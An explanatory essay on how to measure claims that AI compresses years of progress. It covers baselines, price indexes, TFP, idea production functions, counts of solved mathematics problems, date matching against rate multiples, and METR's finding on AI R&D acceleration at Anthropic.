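# How to measure years of progress compressed by AI

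## What a claim of compressed years asserts

Compressed progress is the idea that artificial intelligence can bring about changes in a short time that would otherwise have taken many years. People usually state it as a number of years, such as a century of technology in a decade, or two years of AI development in twelve months. The number is an estimate of how far something has advanced or will advance, measured by the time the same advance once took or would have taken. Economists have long made similar measurements, for instance when they compare living standards across generations, and many of the difficulties they face also apply here.

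The broadest claim of this kind is a forecast about technology as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that unless people collectively agree to slow AI down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". The decade begins once AI systems can together do almost all the mental work of human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that total research effort would then grow far faster than the human research workforce, which grows by about 4% a year.

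Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had made a narrower forecast in October 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress "the progress that human biologists would have achieved" over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. He called this the "compressed 21st century" and described it as a guess. The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, by which he meant roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further out. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that by September 2026 he was urging the industry to slow the improvement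 of its models so that safety measures could catch up.

The most recent claim is about past progress. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded, in a sentence quoted by Chan and Huamani, that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) in the past year as in the two years between October 2023 and October 2025. Outsiders can check only part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

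### Quantity, baseline and attribution

These claims differ in subject and strength of evidence, but in each, someone names a quantity, compares its progress with a baseline, and credits the difference to AI. A claim cannot be tested if any of these parts is missing.

The quantity is often the vaguest part. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean technological progress averaged over all fields, so their definition allows a century of progress in a decade with none in medicine, provided that subjects such as mathematics and computer science moved fast enough. Amodei has at least two quantities in mind. One is the rate of major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR; he counts about one a year and thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. The other is health itself, including cancer deaths and lifespan. Ten times as many discoveries need not make health improve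 ten times as fast over the same years, since treatments still have to go through trials. METR used a much more precise quantity. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR's researchers tracked Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. This measure is narrow, and METR warned that the scores may not reflect progress on broader, less well-defined work. When a speaker names no quantity at all ("AI gave us ten years in one"), they can answer a sceptic who cites sluggish output figures by pointing to theorems instead.

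A *baseline path* is the course that the quantity took, or would have taken, without the AI contribution being measured. The unit of progress is the *baseline year*, the amount the quantity rises in one year on that path. The *rate multiple* is the current rate of progress divided by the baseline rate, so a rate multiple of 2 means two baseline years of progress per calendar year.

Small changes in the baseline affect how strong a claim is, and accounts of the METR finding use different baselines. METR's goes back to October 2023. EconoTimes gives March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison period for METR's overall judgement. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the pace as about twice that of the previous twelve months; Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If progress was already picking up during 2025, those twelve months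 were faster than the average since 2023, so "twice as fast" is a stronger claim on Cotra's baseline than on METR's.

A rate multiple is also incomplete without a time span. A hundred years of progress in one year and a thousand years in ten both have a rate multiple of 100. Amodei is open to something like the second in biology but very sceptical of the first, because some experiments must be done in sequence and cells and animals take time to grow. These delays limit progress less over a decade than over a single year.

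The hardest part to establish is how much of a speedup AI caused. A company's models might improve twice as fast because it bought more chips or hired more people, and a field of medicine might speed up because an epidemic brought in money. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model), and it tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. But it had no decisive evidence for that share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

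Anthropic has put all of these parts into a safety rule. As Cotra paraphrases it, the Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The threshold applies only if automating that research, rather than extra compute or other inputs, plausibly explains the speedup. Without this condition, a very large purchase of chips could trigger the rule.

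### Two meanings of "a century of progress"

Even with all three parts in place, "a century of progress" can mean either a repeat of the changes of the past hundred years or the changes that the next hundred years would have brought without AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use both. They first ask the reader to imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The content of this century is known, so anyone can list it and argue about its size. In a forecast it can serve only as a measure of size, because its developments have already happened. Their forecast concerns all the developments one would expect by 2125 if technology continued at roughly the rate of the last century, delivered in ten years. Nobody knows what those developments are,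 and MacAskill and Moorhouse set their total size from the past century's rate.

Past progress is a safe guide to future progress only if progress is steady, and whether it is steady depends on the scale used to measure it. In his forecast for human lifespan, Amodei notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, almost a doubling, and so regards another doubling, to 150, as "on trend". Repeating the 35-year gain instead of the ratio would give 110.

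Without AI, the next century might also bring less progress than the last one, on any scale of measurement. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that in almost every field, sustaining the same rate of progress takes more research effort as progress accumulates. A future without AI would therefore match the past only if the number of researchers kept growing fast enough. If population growth slowed, and the supply of new researchers slowed with it, the century that AI is supposed to compress would contain less progress, so AI could deliver it more easily.

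The two meanings call for different tests. METR's statement matches one past year's gain with the gain of two specific earlier years, so a person with the scores can check it. Amodei's statement depends on what biologists would have achieved by 2100 without AI, which nobody will be able to observe once laboratories everywhere use it. His suggested ways to estimate this include looking at what people accomplished in the 20th century, extrapolating from the first two decades of the 21st, and asking what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring (CAR-T therapy reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer). These methods could easily give different answers, so a forecaster who wants a fair test has to choose one and write down the baseline path before the results come in.

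### Indexes, deflators and growth rates

Claims about a whole economy are usually about its output. *Nominal output* is the value of what an economy produces in a year at that year's prices. It rises when people produce more, but also when prices rise. *Real output* is adjusted for price changes, so it rises only when people produce more or better things. Claims of compressed growth are almost always about real output.

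Statisticians convert nominal output to real output using an *index*, a single number that summarises many changes. A *price index* summarises how a set of prices changed between two dates, and a *quantity index* does the same for quantities. Dividing the change in nominal output by the change in a price index gives the change in real output. This is called *deflating*, and the price index used is called the *deflator*.

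A hypothetical clinic sells only consultations and genome sequences. In the first year it sells 100 consultations at $50 and 10 genomes at $500, for a total of $10,000. In the second year it sells 100 consultations at $55 and 30 genomes at $200, for a total of $11,500, so nominal output has risen by 15%. At the second year's prices, the first year's sales would have cost 100 × $55 + 10 × $200 = $7,500 instead of $10,000, so the price index is 0.75. Real output therefore grew by a factor of 1.15 / 0.75 ≈ 1.53, or about 53%. Nominal output grew much less because genomes became so much cheaper.

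The measured growth depends on which year's sales the price index uses. The second year's sales would have cost $20,000 at first-year prices, so an index built on them is 11,500 / 20,000, or 0.575, and real output exactly doubles instead of growing by 53%. Both calculations are correct, but they value the extra genomes at different prices. One genome cost as much as ten consultations in the first year and fewer than four in the second. If the clinic's real output normally grew by 5% a year, growth of 53% would equal a little under nine baseline years, and a doubling would equal a little over fourteen.

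That conversion relies on *compound growth*. Each year's growth builds on the last, so an economy that grows 2% a year is about 7.2 times as large after a century, not three times as large. Packing that century into a decade takes growth of about 22% a year. Logarithms make such sums easy, because they turn repeated multiplication into addition. If a quantity grows at a steady yearly rate *g* on its baseline path, and it has in fact gone from Q₀ to Q₁, then

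$$\text{baseline years} = \frac{\ln(Q_1/Q_0)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

The numerator is the *logarithmic growth* of the quantity. When growth is steady, each year adds the same amount on a logarithmic scale, which is the main reason a "year of progress" can work as a unit.

The formula also works for quantities that shrink. Amodei observes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he thinks AI could make reductions of 95% or more possible. At 2% a year, a century lowers the rate by 87%, and a 95% reduction takes about 148 years. By this measure, his forecast exceeds the 50 to 100 years of progress in his summary. He offered his list as a rough indication of scale, so the mismatch does little to refute him, but anyone checking the forecast would need to know which figure to use. Logarithms do not suit every quantity. For example, a test score capped at 100% cannot grow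 at a steady rate for long.

The remaining tool is *total factor productivity*, or TFP: the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Economists calculate it by subtraction:

$$g_{TFP} = g_Y - \alpha\, g_K - (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

Here g_Y is the growth of real output, g_K the growth of capital (machines, buildings, software), g_L the growth of hours worked, and α the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. If α is a third and output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, then TFP grows by 3 − 1.33 − 0.67, or 1%.

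Economists often treat total factor productivity (TFP) as a proxy for technology, since better methods let the same workers and machines produce more. But TFP is whatever output remains after accounting for labour and capital, so it also includes measurement errors. If statisticians overstate price rises, for example, they understate both real output and TFP. TFP growth also doesn't measure how much growth comes from AI. Statisticians count the data centres that AI companies build as capital, so the extra output from having more of them is counted under capital, not TFP.

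### The order of the work

Anyone who produces or judges a figure in years has to make a series of decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. Choose the quantity that counts as progress.
2. Fix the baseline path and convert the change in the quantity into baseline years.
3. If the quantity covers several fields, decide how much weight each gets, because AI will speed up some far more than others.
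4. Allow for goods that did not exist at the earlier date and so have no earlier price.
5. Adjust for changes in the quality of goods that existed at both dates.
6. Separate AI's share from everything else that changed.

In practice, analysts do this work more than once. Correcting the index for new goods or better quality usually changes the baseline path too, because earlier decades also had new goods and improvements that the statistics missed. If an analyst corrects only the AI years, the correction itself will look like acceleration.

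## Choosing the quantity that counts as progress

Research effort leads to discoveries, some discoveries lead to better ways of making things, and those raise incomes and usually welfare. An analyst can measure progress at any point along this chain. AI changes the early parts first, so a measure taken near the start will usually show a larger speedup than one taken near the end, and both can be correct.

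The table gives rounded baseline figures for five candidates, mostly for the United States. A doubling equals 10 years of progress at the baseline rate for one candidate and 70 years for another.

| Quantity | Growth in one baseline year | Baseline years in a doubling | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | about 2% | 35 | Health, leisure, anything without a price |
| TFP | very roughly 1% | 70 | Discoveries that nobody has put to use yet |
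| Consumption-equivalent welfare | about 3% | 21 | Knowledge that changes nobody's life so far |
| Discoveries (papers on AI, for example) | 7% | 10 | How much each one matters |
| Research effort | 4% | 18 | Whether the research finds anything |

### Output and welfare

GDP per person is real output divided by population, and it comes closest to what people mean when they say a country is getting richer. In the United States it has grown by about 2% a year, with interruptions, since 1870. It includes the construction of a new data centre from the day building starts, but a new theorem adds nothing to it. It can also fall when people's lives improve. For example, a drug that gave everyone ten more healthy years after retirement would lower it, because more people would share much the same output.

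In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measure new ideas in the US economy by the average growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in each decade. They estimate that this growth slowed by a factor of about 1.8 between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a baseline year from the 1930s contains nearly as much progress as two from the 2000s. They concede that some TFP growth may come from workers and capital moving to better uses, without new technology. TFP also lags behind discoveries, which affect it only after firms change how they work.

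Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built a broader measure in *Beyond GDP?* (2016). They ask by what factor everyone's consumption in one situation would have to change for a person to find it as good as another, given differences in consumption, leisure, inequality and length of life. In its simplest form, the welfare factor W between an earlier date 0 and a later date 1 is

$$\ln W = \frac{e_1-e_0}{e_0}\,u_1 + \ln\frac{c_1}{c_0} + \left[v(\ell_1)-v(\ell_0)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2\right)$$

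Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure, σ² is the inequality of consumption, and u₁ is the value of a year of life in multiples of a year's consumption.

Suppose a year of life is worth five years' consumption, life expectancy is 75 and rising by 0.2 years annually, and consumption grows by 2% a year. Longer life then adds 0.2/75 × 5, or about 1.3 percentage points, so welfare grows by 3.3% in a baseline year. The 1.3 points are realistic, since Jones and Klenow found that rising life expectancy had added more than a percentage point a year to welfare growth in much of the world. If lifespans doubled to 150, as Amodei forecasts they could, ln W would be 5, or about 150 baseline years, with no change in consumption and possibly no rise in GDP per person.

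The answer is sensitive to the value placed on a year of life. If a year were worth three years' consumption, the same doubling would equal about 107 baseline years. The measure also excludes a discovery until it changes how people live, and Jones and Klenow's version leaves out the natural environment and political freedom.

### Counts of discoveries

Papers, patents, theorems and approved drugs are easier to count than welfare, and the counts are available sooner. But different counts for one field can grow at very different rates. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compiles several for AI. Papers and patents double about every ten years, while an index the paper builds from thousands of machine-learning tests doubles every 2.5 to 3 years. Patents have kept pace with that index since 2012. Computing resources, an input to the research,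 double about every two years.

Suppose the number of papers, the index of tests and computing resources all doubled in a single year. AI research would have made ten years of progress by the long-run trend in papers, about three by the index of tests and two by computing resources. A speaker who wants a big number would choose papers, because they normally grow the most slowly.

Counting also requires a unit, and papers are a poor one because a minor correction and the discovery of DNA's structure each count as one paper. Bloom and colleagues define one idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. This makes ideas comparable across fields, but analysts then have to infer the number of ideas from growth rather than count them directly.

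### Why research effort is not progress

Research effort is the easiest candidate to forecast, since forecasters can extrapolate the number of AI chips and the cost of running a model. But effort is an input to research, and progress per researcher has been falling for decades.

The best-known evidence comes from computer chips, where the number of transistors per chip has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, has therefore fallen by about 6.8% a year.

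At the economy-wide baseline of 4% growth a year, an 18-fold rise in effort would take about 74 years. The actual rise took a little over 40 years, while chip density improved at its usual pace throughout. Using effort as the measure of progress would therefore have wrongly shown a large acceleration.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked. It fell by about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. In company data, which they trust less, it fell in more than 85% of firms. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. A 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund, cited on the blog Nintil, applied the method to Germany and China and also found a decline.

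Some economists had argued that such totals are misleading. If a growing economy keeps inventing new kinds of product, its researchers spread out over more of them, and total effort rises even though research on each product is as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore examined single products such as chips and corn. Research productivity fell for these too, so the spreading of researchers cannot fully explain the decline.

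A better objection to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is that it measures research results in percentages. The paper itself says a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In absolute terms, research productivity has risen rather than fallen. Twenty-one doublings multiply the transistors on a chip about two million times, so each researcher now adds over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as in the early 1970s. The percentage decline still matters for measuring compressed progress, because a baseline year is nearly always defined as a percentage gain.

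Economists express the link between effort and results with an *idea production function*. A standard form is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A its growth rate, S research effort and θ a constant. The exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way: with λ below 1, twice as many people working at once produce less than twice as much. The exponent β captures how much harder the next improvement becomes as technology advances. If λ is 1 and β is 0, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, and a fixed number of them can sustain growth forever. Many growth models assume this, and it is what the evidence from chips and crops contradicts. When β is positive, steady growth requires effort to keep growing. If effort grows at a rate n, technology grows at λn/β.

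### From research effort to a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse infer future research progress from growth in research effort. They compare human research effort, which grows 4% a year, with AI research effort, which grows 25-fold a year or more. The 25-fold figure combines a roughly 2.5-fold annual increase in computing power for running models with a roughly tenfold annual fall in the cost of running a model of given quality. While AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth hardly affects total effort. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, which they expect within two decades and possibly much sooner, total effort grows at close to AI's rate.

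Their conservative scenario for the following decade has AI effort growing only fivefold a year, because training runs have stopped getting bigger. That is still an increase of about ten million times. They use an idea production function with both kinds of diminishing returns to estimate that a century of progress in that decade requires total effort to rise by a factor of 600 or more, or roughly one doubling a year.

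Effort growing at a continuous 4% a year for 100 years rises about 55-fold, and so does effort growing at a continuous 40% a year for 10 years. But the faster path spends a tenth as long at each level of effort, so it contains only a tenth of the research. The figure of 600 may look too high, but a 55-fold rise over 10 years is not enough to match the research done on the slower path.

The production function shows how much this matters. Suppose technology was growing steadily, with effort rising at a rate n, and effort then rises at a faster rate m for T years. The number of baseline years gained is

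$$Y = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\,\ln\!\left[1+\frac{n}{m}\left(e^{\lambda m T}-1\right)\right]$$

With n at 4%, m at 40%, T at 10 and λ at 1, this gives about 46 years. With λ at 0.5, which represents serious crowding, it gives about 25 years. The exponent β drops out because steady baseline growth already reflects how fast ideas get harder to find.

The formula also gives the rise in effort needed for a full century of progress, which is about 900-fold with λ at 1 and about 27,000-fold with λ at one half. The first figure is of the same order as MacAskill and Moorhouse's. Both are well below the roughly ten-million-fold rise that fivefold annual growth would produce in a decade. With λ at 1, that growth would yield about 310 baseline years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also report more than three hundred. So the argument still works with ordinary diminishing returns, provided that the rest of it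 holds.

Several of its other assumptions are open to doubt, including that more and cheaper copies of a model are equivalent to more researchers and that companies devote a significant fraction of their AI to research. The production function comes from a period when effort grew by about 4% a year, but the conservative scenario applies it to growth of 400% a year.

The biggest doubt about MacAskill and Moorhouse's basic model is that it treats progress as a product of thinking alone, though much research also needs laboratories, materials and time. They allow for this by requiring ten times more effort, for a total of about 10,000-fold.

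Whether a factor of ten is enough depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for equipment. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate that equipment and other capital account for about 20% of what research organisations produce, and they use a production function in which enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of capital. Under that function, if laboratories did not grow, a 600-fold rise in research input would need about 3,000 times as much thinking. That is five times the 600-fold increase, so a factor of ten would cover it.

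The result changes greatly if thinking and equipment are harder to substitute for each other. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1 in Douglas and Verstyuk's function. If the elasticity is one half and the share is still 20%, research input can rise at most fivefold while laboratories stay the same size, however much thinking AI supplies. A decade at five times the normal input gives about 27 baseline years, even with λ at 1.

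MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that laboratories would grow. Equipment would become the scarce input, so investors would pay for more of it, companies would move people from desk work to running experiments, and robots would eventually take over that work. AI could also design better experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some tests with simulations. This is plausible over a decade, but it makes the forecast depend on how fast people can build things, which is much harder to extrapolate than the cost of running a model.

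More equipment doesn't speed up experiments that must run in sequence. If each new treatment for a disease has to wait for the results of a five-year trial of the last one, a century has room for twenty trials and a decade for two. Other fields would have to progress faster to make up the difference in MacAskill and Moorhouse's average.

### Counting solved mathematics problems

Mathematics needs almost no laboratories, and AI's effect on it is already visible. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of them people or AI systems had resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann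 hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Mathematicians resolved at most 31 of the listed problems in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or about 0.9 a year. At that rate, 32 solutions in six months equal at least 35 baseline years, a rate multiple of at least 70. Measured against the record year of four solutions, they equal eight baseline years, a rate multiple of 16.

The data do not show that AI has mainly solved easy problems, such as conjectures that a computer can refute by finding a single counterexample. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 21%, among the 372 problems in OpenAI's mass release of AI-written papers in October.

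Anyone can repeat a ranking by mentions, and it does not rely on one expert's taste. But it measures attention, so a conjecture will rank high if many authors assume it in order to prove other things, or if it belongs to a large field whose members publish a lot. Old problems have also had longer to collect mentions. A problem tends to stop collecting mentions as an open question once someone solves it, so unless the ranking is rebuilt for each year, it will contain too few of the problems that mathematicians solved in the 1990s, and the human baseline will look too low.

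Weighting problems differently gives different estimates of progress. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare problems in pairs, judging their importance by criteria such as reach across fields and scientific impact. Leech and colleagues count 90 of these 500 problems (18%) in OpenAI's October release, which came out on a single day. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another approach, in which mathematicians sort problems into tiers of significance.

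The denominator matters at least as much as the ranking. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems, so its 372 results are a success rate of 9%. Since 63% of the results were full solutions, the rate for those is about 6%. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, and djbinder's 32 are less than a tenth of one per cent of that total. The top 100 are a small sample that people chose for their fame, so they are much more informative about famous problems than about mathematics as a whole.

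Even within the top 100, an equal count gives the first and the hundredth problem the same weight. If each problem were instead weighted by one divided by its rank, 32 solutions could make up anywhere from 7% to 78% of the list's total weight, depending on which problems were solved.

A tally of solved problems also ignores partial progress, which is common. ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 problems as open with special cases solved. In October, for example, one of OpenAI's papers proved that the zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in the outer parts of the region where they could lie. Earlier proofs had excluded only a sliver of that region. A tally would count nothing for this result and one solved problem in November, when the full Riemann hypothesis was proved.

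Any fixed list of problems also runs out. Mathematicians had solved at least four of the 100 before the AI results, so at most 64 remain. At the pace of those six months, all of them would be solved within a year, and the measure would then show no progress however much mathematicians and their models achieved. It would probably become misleading sooner, because the remaining problems are likely to be the hardest, so the count would slow even if AI kept improving.

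Publishing a list of problems also draws far more effort to them than unlisted problems get, so a high solution rate on the list does not carry over to the rest of mathematics. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, compares a problem list to a target painted on one's field, and describes how someone can now paste a published conjecture into a chatbot and wait an hour or two for an answer.

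The list also misses new questions. Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and it became one of the central questions of theoretical computer science, but a list from 1992 could not have contained it. Koucký and Rozhoň, in *TCS500 benchmark*, make the cut-off explicit by including only computer science problems that were open on 1 January 2026. This makes the test clean, but it gives no credit for good questions asked after that date. An analyst could rebuild the list every year, though a question that is a few months old has hardly any mentions to rank it by.

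Some mathematicians think solved problems were never the right quantity to count. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes human understanding as the real product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as its countable residue. If so, a proof that nobody has understood is incomplete progress, and people understand proofs much more slowly than AI now writes them.

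The delay also matters to someone who cares only about practical benefits. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some to follow if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas in them, or if people let AI do both the understanding and the applying. Until then, a year could bring decades of progress in solved problems but only ordinary growth in TFP.

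## Fixing the baseline and converting an index into years

After choosing a quantity and recording how far it has risen, an analyst still has to convert the rise into years. People use two methods, which give the same result when the baseline path is a straight line on the chosen scale but can otherwise give very different ones.

### Date matching and the rate multiple

*Date matching* means finding the date at which the baseline path reaches the level observed now. If Q(T) is the level observed at the current date T, and B(t) is the level of the baseline path at date t, the matched date t* is the solution of

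$$B(t^*) = Q(T)$$

If the two paths were level at some starting date T₀, then t* − T₀ baseline years of progress have occurred since. Suppose T₀ is 2026, and by 2028 the quantity has reached the level that the baseline path would have reached in 2036 (t*). Ten baseline years of progress have then occurred in two calendar years, and the quantity is eight years ahead of the baseline.

The rate multiple compares speeds:

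$$R = \frac{1}{b}\cdot\frac{Q(T)-Q(T_0)}{T-T_0}$$

Here b is the amount that Q rises in one baseline year. Multiplying R by the number of calendar years gives the number of baseline years.

If an economy would have grown by 2% a year, the logarithm of its baseline output is a straight line, so both methods give the same answer. If it instead grows by 10% in one year, it makes ln 1.10 / ln 1.02, or about 4.8, baseline years of progress. Dividing 10% by 2% gives 5, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails at higher growth rates. If output doubles in one year, the economy makes 35 baseline years of progress, while the shortcut gives 50.

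Date matching is older than the debate about AI. Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, proposed the S-time-distance, which measures how far apart in time two series reach the same level. If life expectancy reaches 70 in one country in 1990 and in another in 2005, the second country is 15 years behind, even if the two never differ by more than a few years of life. Sicherl's companion statistic, the S-time-step, is the time a single series takes to climb from one level to the next. A gap in years is easy to understand, and Sicherl offered it as a complement to the usual comparisons at a given date.

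### What happens when the scale changes

Many indexes of progress have no natural scale. A test score can be the share of questions answered correctly, the odds of answering one correctly, or a percentile, and all three rank the test-takers in the same order. An *order-preserving rescaling* changes the number given to each level but keeps higher levels higher.

Date matching gives the same date under every such rescaling. If the baseline path reaches today's level in 2036, the rescaled baseline path also reaches today's rescaled level in 2036, because rescaling keeps equal levels equal.

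The rate multiple, by contrast, depends on the scale of the index. Take an index that stands at 100, 110, 120 and 140 in four successive years. On the plain scale it rises by 10 a year and then by 20, so the last step is 2.0 times the earlier pace. On a logarithmic scale it rises by an average of 0.091 a year and then by 0.154, which is about 1.7 times the earlier pace. If the analyst squares the values, the multiple is about 2.4. If only the order of the four levels is meaningful, they could equally be 1, 2, 3 and 3.5, in which case progress slowed by half. The only rescalings that always preserve the rate multiple are those that multiply every value by the same positive number and add the same constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

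Suppose these four numbers describe a poor country, and a richer one passed 120 in 1990 and 140 in 1994. The poor country rose from 120 to 140 in one year, a rise that took the richer one four. This comparison is the same on a plain, logarithmic or any other scale.

The same kind of comparison works with real AI data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes scores for well over a hundred models on its Capabilities Index. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. The first model to score at least that much was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, so Moonshot was a little over four months behind. Rescaling the index would not change that lag, but noise in the scores could. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, and repeating the comparison with each end of that interval gives a lag of about three to seven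 months.

### A frontier has no past path

Moonshot's lag is easy to measure because another company had already reached the same levels. The most impressive claims of compressed progress are about the levels that the leading model is reaching now, which nobody has reached before. The matched date for these levels is in a future that has not happened, and will not happen if AI really is speeding up progress.

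METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress in one recent year as in the two years before it is a rate multiple expressed in years. METR could not match the October 2026 scores to an earlier date, because they are higher than any from 2023 to 2025. It instead compared the size of the latest gain with the size of earlier gains lower down the scale. This comparison holds only if a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

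An analyst can observe how early a model arrived only if the baseline later reaches the same score. OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it scored 136.6 in September 2024. The first conventional model to score at least as high was GPT-4.5, in February 2025, so if conventional models are the baseline, o1-mini was about five and a half months early. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o1, scored 142.7 in December 2024, and no conventional model in Epoch AI's baseline ever reached that score. To say how early o1 was, an analyst has to forecast, extending the conventional models' path beyond its last data point.

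How they extend it matters a great deal. The best score in Epoch AI's September 2026 data was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. The table gives three forecasts of when conventional models would have reached that score. Each is a curve drawn through the two ends of the line that Epoch AI fitted to the conventional models.

| Assumption about the baseline path | Date it reaches 162.5 | Lead of Claude Fable 5 |
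|---|---|---|
| The same number of points every year | May 2029 | 2.9 years |
| The same percentage growth every year | October 2028 | 2.4 years |
| The same percentage growth, after subtracting 100 from every score | September 2027 | 1.3 years |

Subtracting 100 is legitimate because the zero of this index is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing one model at 130 and another at 150. Over the two years with data from conventional models, the three curves stay less than one point apart, far less than the scatter of the models around them. So we can't determine from these data whether the lead is 1.3 years or 2.9 years.

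One way around this is to ask forecasters for dates. The question would be "in what year would this have happened if AI had not helped with the research?", which requires no scale. This works best for events that people can recognise without an index. If number theorists in 2024 had given 2070 as their median date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the proof of November 2026 came about 43 years early by their estimate. A forecaster may have a private scale in mind, but two forecasters with different scales can still compare dates.

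The drawback is that the forecasters' mistakes carry over into the estimate. If they are too pessimistic about what people could have done alone, the error will look like acceleration, and nobody can check it afterwards. Informed people make large errors about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year in which METR found roughly 2 times. A careful analyst would therefore collect the dates in advance, from many people, and publish the spread along with the median.

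### The objection that capability has no scale

Gregory Lewis, a researcher then on contract to the research group Forethought, made a more general objection in August 2026. Saying that AI is improving twice as fast, or even that it is accelerating, requires an *interval scale*, on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement. Temperature is measured on such a scale, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that AI capability has no interval scale, and that every existing measure keeps capability levels in roughly the right order but distorts the gaps between them by unknown amounts.

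His best illustration uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length judged by how long people need. This was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was an advance of 1.3, against about 13 between GPT-2 in 2019 and Opus 4.5. Most people would find the second description more sensible, but the measurements don't establish that it is the right one. The time horizon at least has natural units, which most other measures don't.

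The Capabilities Index is harder to defend, because its spacing comes from an assumed curve that links a model's ability to its score on each test. Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor worry, since other reasonable curves would give much the same broad picture. He is more concerned that the tests change along with the models, because people write new tests to separate the models of the day. If newer tests separate models more sharply than the index allows for, steady progress will look like a burst.

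This objection doesn't apply to claims about order, such as that one model is better than another or that a given model was the first to pass some level, because they don't depend on intervals. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to Moonshot's lag of about four months or to comparisons between an event and a forecast of its date. Most of the objection also doesn't apply to quantities with natural units, such as dollars or deaths, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's progress. Even with these units, someone still has to choose whether to count equal amounts or equal percentages as equal steps, as with the productivity of chip researchers.

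Lewis's argument is a serious problem for claims that take a rate multiple from a composite index, including "two years of AI progress in one". METR's sentence remains true of the scores on Anthropic's index, but Lewis's argument undermines the inference from those scores to AI capability in general.

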